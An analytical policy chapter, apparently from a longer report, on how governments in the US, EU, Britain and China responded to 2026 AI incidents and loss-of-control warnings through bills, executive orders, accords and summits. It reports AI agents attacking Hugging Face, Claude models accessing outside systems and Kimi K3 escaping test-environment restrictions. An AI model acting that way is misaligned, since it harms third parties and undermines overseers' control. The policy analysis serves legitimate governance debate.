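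The objection that one state ends up governing the others is harder to answer. Newsom replied that Congress had not acted. Congress can override the states at any time, but it has found this difficult without offering a standard of its own. Some campaigners worry that it will adopt a weak one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement of SB 53 depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group's president, Brad Carson, also helps run Public First.

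A separate argument is that laws made early may measure the wrong thing, as Newsom complained about the size of models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a model built next year may fall below the threshold and still be as dangerous as one above it was when the law passed. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but legislators would still have to adopt them. New York's original bill addressed the problem more directly by also covering smaller models that learn from a larger one's output, if they cost more than $5 million to train (New York State Senate). The final version leaves this out.

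Opponents could add that the first laws failed their first real test, since they did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. But a year before the attack, New York's legislators had passed a reporting rule that probably covered such an attack, so it was possible to get a better law without waiting for more evidence.

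## How the US government responded to the warnings of 2026

While the states relied mainly on disclosure, in 2026 the federal government began to intervene over particular AI models. By 4 December Congress had enacted none of the major frontier AI bills before it, so federal action that year came from the president and his departments, and much of it was voluntary for companies.

### June: a voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

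On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Its aims included cutting burdensome regulation, protecting American inventions from theft and hardening computer systems against attack, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Its main provision for frontier developers was a request that they give the government access to each new model for up to 30 days before release. Companies could decline, and the order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

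Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, Fortune (2026) reported. This is unsurprising, since they could refuse what it requested. Anthropic was already limiting its Mythos model to a group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies, though it added another 150 organisations that same day. A week later, Amodei said the order should go further. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

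On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further than the order had described, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

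This was probably the toughest federal action against an AI developer all year, and it came before both the July attack and the September warnings. It is hard to judge from outside. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

### July and August: Congress after the Hugging Face attack

Some members of Congress were working on frontier AI legislation before OpenAI's agents attacked anybody. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted a bill by 4 June that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

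Obernolte and Trahan were also among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. This version set duties according to a developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports and model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. It also set uniform national standards so that companies would not face different rules in each state (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

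Democrat Ted Lieu's bipartisan "kill switch" bill appeared on the same day. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, connected the bill with the attack. But two days is very little time to write a bill and find a supporter in the other party, so Lieu had probably started earlier and the attack gave him a good moment to announce it.

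The Hugging Face attack had a more direct influence in August, when it led Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, to seek language on containing AI models in the FRONTIER Act. He also wanted a markup in September, where a committee would amend the bill and vote on it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

### September: warnings and a lawsuit

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, responded to the essay and to Coxon's resignation. He wrote that it was fair to ask whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cited the experts' warnings and the rogue agents. He considered independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas, but thought only legislation could impose them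 on every company.

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, went further that month with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

Amodei's own plan might have broken antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Two carmakers can't agree to release new cars less often, and a court might rule that two AI companies can't agree to train models more slowly, even for safety. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

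Less than a week after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of a deal, particularly when none of them said how much to slow down. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers wary of further meetings between the companies.

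Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that limited every company would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with one another. This gives a company that wants to slow down a practical reason to ask for regulation.

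### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page agreement at the White House. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

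1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

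The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four layers limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

The accord has no legal force. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord's text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this.

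Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence", signed the same day, was binding, but only on federal agencies.

The accord had some effect. Hashim and colleagues reported that the administration's new Super Intelligence Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This sets a deadline for the accord's third layer, though it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed it. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The resemblance is fairly loose, because an outside auditor who visits occasionally would satisfy the accord but would see much less than someone with an employee's access.

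### The incident hotline with China

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House also announced a hotline for the US and Chinese governments to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed the hotline in a footnote to his November essay.

A hotline could help in a case like July's. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it, and a government in that position might suspect a foreign state. A quick message could prevent retaliation for an accident. But a government can only report an accident it knows about, and OpenAI took eleven days to notice its own agents. A hotline also does not commit either country to building less AI or building it more slowly.

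Trump seems to have wanted no more than this. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down proposals for joint safety work despite the progress at the summit. A government can exchange accident reports with a rival and still refuse to discuss limits.

### The bills in Congress by December

Members of Congress made several more proposals that autumn. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for governing frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). On 19 November three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed two weeks later. Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, promising oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development,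 according to his press release on Targeted News Service.

The table compares these two bills with the revised FRONTIER Act and the Sanders–Casar ban. The size tiers come from the FRONTIER Act's July text. Details of the ban come from Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Sanders–Casar ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
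| What triggers the rules | Developing frontier models, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Releasing an advanced model | Deploying a frontier model, even only inside the company | Building superintelligence or a system with listed "precursor" traits |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
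| Power to block a model | Yes, if it is dangerous | Yes, since every release needs approval | Yes, with emergency powers to halt a model | The law itself forbids it |
| Effect on state law | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Leaves stronger state laws in place | A federal ban would apply in every state |

The bills differ in how they would block a model's release. The MONITOR Act bars release until the regulator approves the model, so delay hurts the company. Under the SAFE AI Act, the regulator has to issue an order to stop a release, which means that delay helps the company. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. They call the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three Commerce Department bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

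They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two bills rely on independent organisations for checks. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under that wording, Hugging Face could presumably have held OpenAI liable for the July attack. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties for companies that break the rules.

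The bill's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the tasks AI can complete would be 32 times as long by then.

The Sanders–Casar ban has to define what it forbids before anybody has built it, and it tries to catch dangerous systems early by listing "precursor" traits. Reason objected in its headline that such a list may outlaw AI that people already use. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress.

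### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his second essay on pacing on 30 November. In it, he sets out five principles for legislation and rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter issue about the essay, gives most of the details in the table.

| Principle | What Amodei wants | Closest match in the bills |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess every frontier model once training or internal use begins | SAFE AI Act: safety frameworks, and tests before internal use |
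| Testing and auditing | The government, or testers it licenses, can block a release or a training run | All three Commerce Department bills let the government block a dangerous model |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work in the company with access like an employee's | SAFE AI Act, with government evaluators |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | The law limits how fast AI can be used to build the next AI | SAFE AI Act: the regulator can require "meaningful human oversight" |
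| Pacing | An agency blocks models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards | SAFE AI Act: the regulator can limit growth in capabilities |

The SAFE AI Act therefore contains some version of all five, but the last two are powers the regulator might never use. The act's limits could apply to capabilities or to the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which would presumably include computing power. Amodei considered both approaches in September and now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap on computing power would slow careful and careless developers equally.

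Anthropic already has a voluntary version of the speed limit, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait gives staff time to find problems before the model does much research, but it does less to slow development, since two weeks is only about an eighth of METR's doubling time.

The essay's proposals go far beyond the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale set in California's SB 53, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. AI companies could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. Hashim (2026) argued in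 *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous release.

Six weeks later, Amodei was proposing that an agency be able to stop a model's training even when no disaster was imminent. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train and thinks it received too little attention. Amodei also asked for a defined procedure, to avoid what he calls arbitrary and secretive decisions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that request, because it lost the use of two products for almost three weeks in June. The request is still reasonable, because a government that can block a model in secret can do so to punish a critic.

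A few hours later, OpenAI published its own essay, in which Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise only as developers proved that their safeguards worked. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh points out that the plan gives government no role and includes no means of enforcement. If a competitor ignored the limits, OpenAI would have to either break them too or risk falling behind.

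### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to all these proposals is that China would overtake the United States. The argument has four premises: Chinese developers are close behind, they would not slow down if American companies did, the United States could not force them to, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers a slowdown is meant to reduce.

Amodei accepts part of the first. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but in his September essay Amodei limited any slowdown to the length of that lead. The size of the lead is therefore crucial, but it is hard to measure. A country could be nine months ahead on one benchmark and three on another, and a secret project might not appear on any.

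The second premise is plausible as long as nobody has asked China. A Chinese company gains customers and prestige if its American rivals wait. But the Chinese government also has reason to fear an AI system that nobody can control, and it agreed to the hotline. Trump's refusal to discuss joint safety work makes the premise more likely to come true. Amodei wants to negotiate, but only on terms each side can verify.

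He responds mainly to the third premise, arguing that the United States can slow Chinese developers by restricting their supply of advanced chips. He supports three bills on this. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates why these restrictions matter so much to his plan. It assumes that both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed.

Suppose American companies have a nine-month lead and cut their speed by half. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they catch up after 18 months. By then the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has gained nine months for safety work. If chip controls reduce the Chinese to three-quarters of full speed, they need 36 months to catch up, and the slowdown gains 18 months. That is within the year or two Amodei hopes for, and it would not require China's agreement.

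The calculation depends on the controls working. Parekh reports that Amodei and Huang have disagreed over China all year. Both have a financial interest in the outcome, since Huang's company sells the chips and Amodei's would benefit from holding back Chinese competitors. Amodei's two approaches to China are also in tension, because Beijing may be less willing to sign a safety agreement while the United States is trying to cut China's chip supply. And if American companies use up their lead in 2027 and the most dangerous models arrive in 2028, they will have no extra time left when they need it.

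People disagree most about the fourth premise. Those who think developers can keep control of advanced AI should worry mainly about who gets it first, but those who think developers probably can't have less reason to care, since an American system that escaped human control could be as dangerous as a Chinese one. The same person might also answer differently for a three-month slowdown than for a five-year one.

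Even if all four premises are true, they don't count against every proposal. Audits and incident reports slow a company only a little, and better security against theft would help keep America's lead. The argument is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone, which Amodei also opposes.

### How far the warnings caused the response

There is good evidence that the year's incidents influenced what politicians wrote. The accord asks companies to prevent their models from accessing other systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino links this language to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of Claude models accessing outside systems. Before July, few people would have thought to include such a clause in a two-page agreement.

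Two of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors also cited the incidents as a reason. Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Don Beyer cited recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Their Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, mentioned neither the incidents nor the warnings. She said companies should show that they had "done their homework", and that Utah should be free to set its own safeguards. These statements don't prove what motivated the sponsors, because politicians choose reasons they expect voters to like.

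The effect of the incidents is harder to separate from that of the warnings. Schiff wrote his 13 September article in response to that week's warnings, and the monitors he praised were close to what Amodei had proposed the day before. His bill followed within three months. But he also wrote that he had been hearing about threats to humanity for years. The July attack may have persuaded him to take those threats more seriously, or the companies' support for regulation may have made a bill look possible.

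The voluntary testing order, Obernolte and Trahan's draft, and the action against Anthropic all date from June, so neither the July attack nor the September warnings could have caused them. Alarm over Mythos is a more likely cause of the testing order. Later events seem to have influenced what the federal government proposed more than its decision to propose anything.

The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, when AI was unpopular and Trump had reason to show that he was doing something about it. The companies also had reason to sign, because a voluntary agreement might postpone a law. Either motive could have led to a similar document even if nobody sincerely feared losing control, though it would probably have lacked the clause about hacking.

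The elections may also explain the year's most surprising change, which concerned state laws. In June and July, the leading House proposals would have limited what states could do. By December, none of the three Commerce Department bills overrode stronger state laws. In between, Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and the revised FRONTIER Act no longer formally had Obernolte's name on it. Regardless of what researchers say about superintelligence, a Democrat drafting a bill for 2027 has less need to offer Republicans pre-emption of state laws. But the bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

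## Europe, Britain, China and international agreements

The European Union and China both had binding rules on AI before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Britain had no law on frontier AI, although its government spoke more openly about losing control of AI than the EU did.

### The EU's law began with product safety

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The draft treated AI much as EU law already treated toys and medical devices, whose makers must check that they meet safety requirements before selling them. It also aimed to protect fundamental rights. It classified systems as "high-risk" based on their use. For example, software that ranked job applicants was high-risk because it could discriminate, and software in a medical device was high-risk because it could injure a patient.

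The draft required that a person supervising a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, for example with a "stop" button. That clause was mainly about supervisors who might trust a machine too much, and it did not address machines that resist being stopped.

General-purpose models fitted badly into this scheme because they have no single use. EU governments had begun working on the problem before ChatGPT made it urgent. The final law, published in July 2024, has a separate chapter on such models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

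The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in its list of possible systemic risks. That phrase comes from the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The list also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The fear of losing control therefore entered the law late, after its main structure was in place. The preamble imposes no duties, but under the EU's code of practice, developers are expected to assess the risk of losing control.

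### What the EU has delayed

In June 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the aim was to help companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions. The amendment delayed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the related technical standards. They published the first of these standards in October 2026.

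| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
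| Ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images | Not in the original law | 2 December 2026 |

The long delays affect only the part of the law that dates from 2021. The duties most relevant to loss of control are already in force, so the Omnibus is not evidence that the EU has stopped worrying about frontier AI.

The legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only buy time. Raposo thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who fears loss of control might complain that the frontier chapter demands too little. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would.

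The European Commission's *AI Act* presents the law as a way both to address AI's risks and to give Europe "a leading role globally".

### Britain since Bletchley

Britain's Conservative government hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park and set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, included a vaguer version of the promise, but no bill followed.

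In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it more work on crime and national security. It continued to study loss of control. In August 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of one of its test environments, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

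In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's directors then warned that they believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

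Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports the institute's measurements of AI's cyber skills. The length of hacking tasks that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, which raised the annual growth rate from about threefold to more than fivefold. Like METR's time horizons, these figures measure what AI can do rather than whether people can control it.

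Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He called for international agreement on four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and the public should be confident that AI does good.

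His most immediate example was a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI had probably assisted. If criminals used AI tools in it, that was misuse. The attack showed why Britain needed better cyber defences, but it was little evidence that AI would escape its operators' control.

Asked about an AI bill, Burnham said international principles should come first. As of 2 December there was no timetable for legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Putting international principles first makes some sense, since most leading developers are American or Chinese and Britain has limited power over them. But Britain could require tests before companies sell their models to British customers, and one leading developer, Google DeepMind, is based in London.

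Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had given a different reason in September. He said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the computing infrastructure and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright law doesn't ban training in Britain, but a developer who uses unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners. A developer with enough money could also buy licences, and copyright owners have no reason to care whether a model is safe.

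In *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI. It noted that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The government has no legal right to examine a model before release and no adequate power to halt a dangerous one, and reporting AI incidents is not compulsory.

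Ministers may get some of these powers without a separate AI law. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham conceded that the bill would not fully deal with the problems AI raises.

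### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, concentrates on persuading individual politicians. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

In September 2026 it published a letter asking Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence and seek an international agreement. More than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament signed, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A ban is a much stronger demand than regulation, so the lower number doesn't mean that support had fallen. But the signatories were only about 5% of Parliament.

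Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the ban in a bill he introduced on 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Sobel used a procedure that lets an ordinary MP make a short speech proposing a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and the government said this one was not the right approach.

Burnham later put AI at the top of Britain's plans for the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. This was close to the letter's second request. ControlAI may have influenced him, but he was under similar pressure from the AI Security Institute, the companies and the news. His proposals are also much weaker than a ban.

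### What "controllable" means in China

Chinese official texts often call for AI to be "safe and controllable", but "controllable" can mean several things. In China's 2015 national security law, it describes core information technology that the country can rely on without foreign suppliers having power over it. The government is also concerned with controlling information. Its 2023 rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and chatbots that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment.

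More recent texts also describe the relationship between people and machines in terms of control. A safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times reports that the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a later framework warned of a possible self-accelerating trend in AI.

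An AI system can be under control in one of these senses but not in another. A chatbot that answers every question, including ones about banned political subjects, is under its user's control but not the state's. An AI agent that nobody can switch off is out of control in a sense that would worry any government.

China has begun to write rules for keeping AI agents under human control. Guidelines from May 2026 require developers of AI agents to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and recommend that users keep the power to make final decisions. In July, President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control".

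### China's plans for a law

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, announced that China would speed up work on AI legislation and safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and software flaws. The Chinese news site ifeng linked the timing to that year's accidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

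The announcement could also reflect a wish for an orderly AI industry. A government with that aim would probably make a similar plan even if it weren't worried about losing control of AI. According to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), Wang was speaking at a press conference on new sources of economic growth. The plans include transition periods to ease the burden on companies and "sandboxes", which let firms try new products under relaxed rules.

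The promise of faster work on the law may also not mean that it will pass soon. The same agency had already promised to speed up the law on 31 July, as IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported, and China's cabinet first put an AI law on its agenda in 2023. China still had no single national AI law in November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

### How to read the *Qiushi* essay

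On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published Qing Yuan's (2026) essay on governing AI worldwide, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website republished the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), so the editors probably did not consider it a mistake.

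On a more cautious reading, the essay gives the journal's own view and doesn't announce a change of policy. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some Chinese readers read the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The warning is also only one sentence in a paragraph that covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons.

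The essay can also be read as arguing for a larger Chinese role in writing the rules. It praises a new international AI organisation in Shanghai, criticises export controls, and accuses unnamed countries of bypassing the United Nations. A July commentary on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), had drawn a similar lesson from the Hugging Face attack. It treated loss of control as a real danger, blamed America's market-led approach for neglecting safety, and said Europe's strict rules held back innovation.

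These readings are compatible, because a government can fear a danger and still use it to criticise its rivals. It is less clear what China's leaders would give up to avoid the danger. Thorbecke reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. The essay suggests that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and public health. Starting there may be the only realistic way to build trust, but it would postpone the hardest questions about frontier AI.

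### Do more worried countries have stricter laws?

If public fear produced regulation, the most worried countries would tend to have the strictest laws. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries provides a rough test. Pew asked 28,333 adults outside the United States, and Americans in separate surveys, its recurring US question about concern and excitement over AI.

| Country | More concerned than excited | General national AI law in mid-2025 |
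|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | None |
| Italy | 50% | The EU's AI Act |
| Australia | 49% | None |
| Greece | 47% | The EU's AI Act |
| South Korea | 16% | Passed in December 2024, in force from January 2026 |

These countries show no simple link between public concern about AI and laws regulating it. Americans were three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned about AI, but South Korea had passed a general AI law and the United States had not. The EU proposed its AI law in 2021, before most Europeans had used a chatbot.

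Pew's survey did not cover China, but the polling company Ipsos included it in *AI Monitor 2024*, for which it interviewed 23,685 adults in 32 countries. In China, 83% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Yet China already had compulsory security assessments for many chatbots. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because Ipsos surveys people online and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country's population. Some people in China may also be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes.

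A comparison of a few countries can't show whether public concern leads to regulation. Concern might help produce a strict law and then decline because the law reassures people. Neither survey question mentions losing control, and both surveys came before the events of 2026. A better test would follow many countries for years and check whether rising concern comes before new rules.

Public demand for AI regulation may depend on trust in regulators as well as worry about AI, since people who expect a government to regulate badly have less reason to ask it for more rules. Across the countries in Pew's survey, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

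### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Since 2023, governments have held four large summits on AI. The main statements from them are not legally binding.

| Summit | Who signed | What the statement said about losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | "Issues of control" could create substantial risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | AI that evades human oversight or copies itself without permission could pose severe risks |
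| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | No specific commitment |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No specific commitment |

The Seoul summit came closest to limiting what developers could do. Sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below a threshold. But the companies set their own thresholds, and no government could punish them for abandoning the promise.

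Later summits attracted more countries but paid less attention to losing control. This was partly because the hosts had other priorities. France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted poorer countries to share in AI's benefits. American policy had also changed. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Britain refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it thought the statement did too little on national security, so a refusal to sign could reflect concern about safety.

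A broad agreement is easier to reach when it requires little of its signatories. The United States and China could both sign in New Delhi without accepting inspections or limits on their developers. The Bletchley declaration was not binding either, but its wording appears in the preamble of the EU's AI Act, so a summit statement can influence laws written elsewhere.

### The UN panel and the plans for 2027

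The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members are experts who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The panel assesses research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and reports to a regular dialogue between governments. It can't inspect companies or recommend particular policies, and military AI is outside its remit.

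The panel's mandate includes nothing specific about how to prevent loss of control. Its reports could still help governments agree on how serious the danger is, much as climate scientists' reports have done for global warming. But AI models change faster than the climate, and much of the best evidence about them belongs to the companies that build them.

The United States and China, the two leading AI countries, have also begun to discuss the subject directly. Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he and Xi had agreed to create "joint guardrails" for AI, in addition to their countries' incident hotline. jacquesthibs notes that China's short account of the meeting adds little detail. Trump sounded more cooperative than he did after his September summit with Xi, when he refused joint safety work, but his remark doesn't show that either country has accepted a limit on its developers.

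Burnham hopes to get G20 members, including both countries, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before then. If progress continues at the rate METR has measured, AI models will be able to complete tasks about ten times as long by the time the leaders meet. Burnham has acknowledged that governments may have to act sooner.
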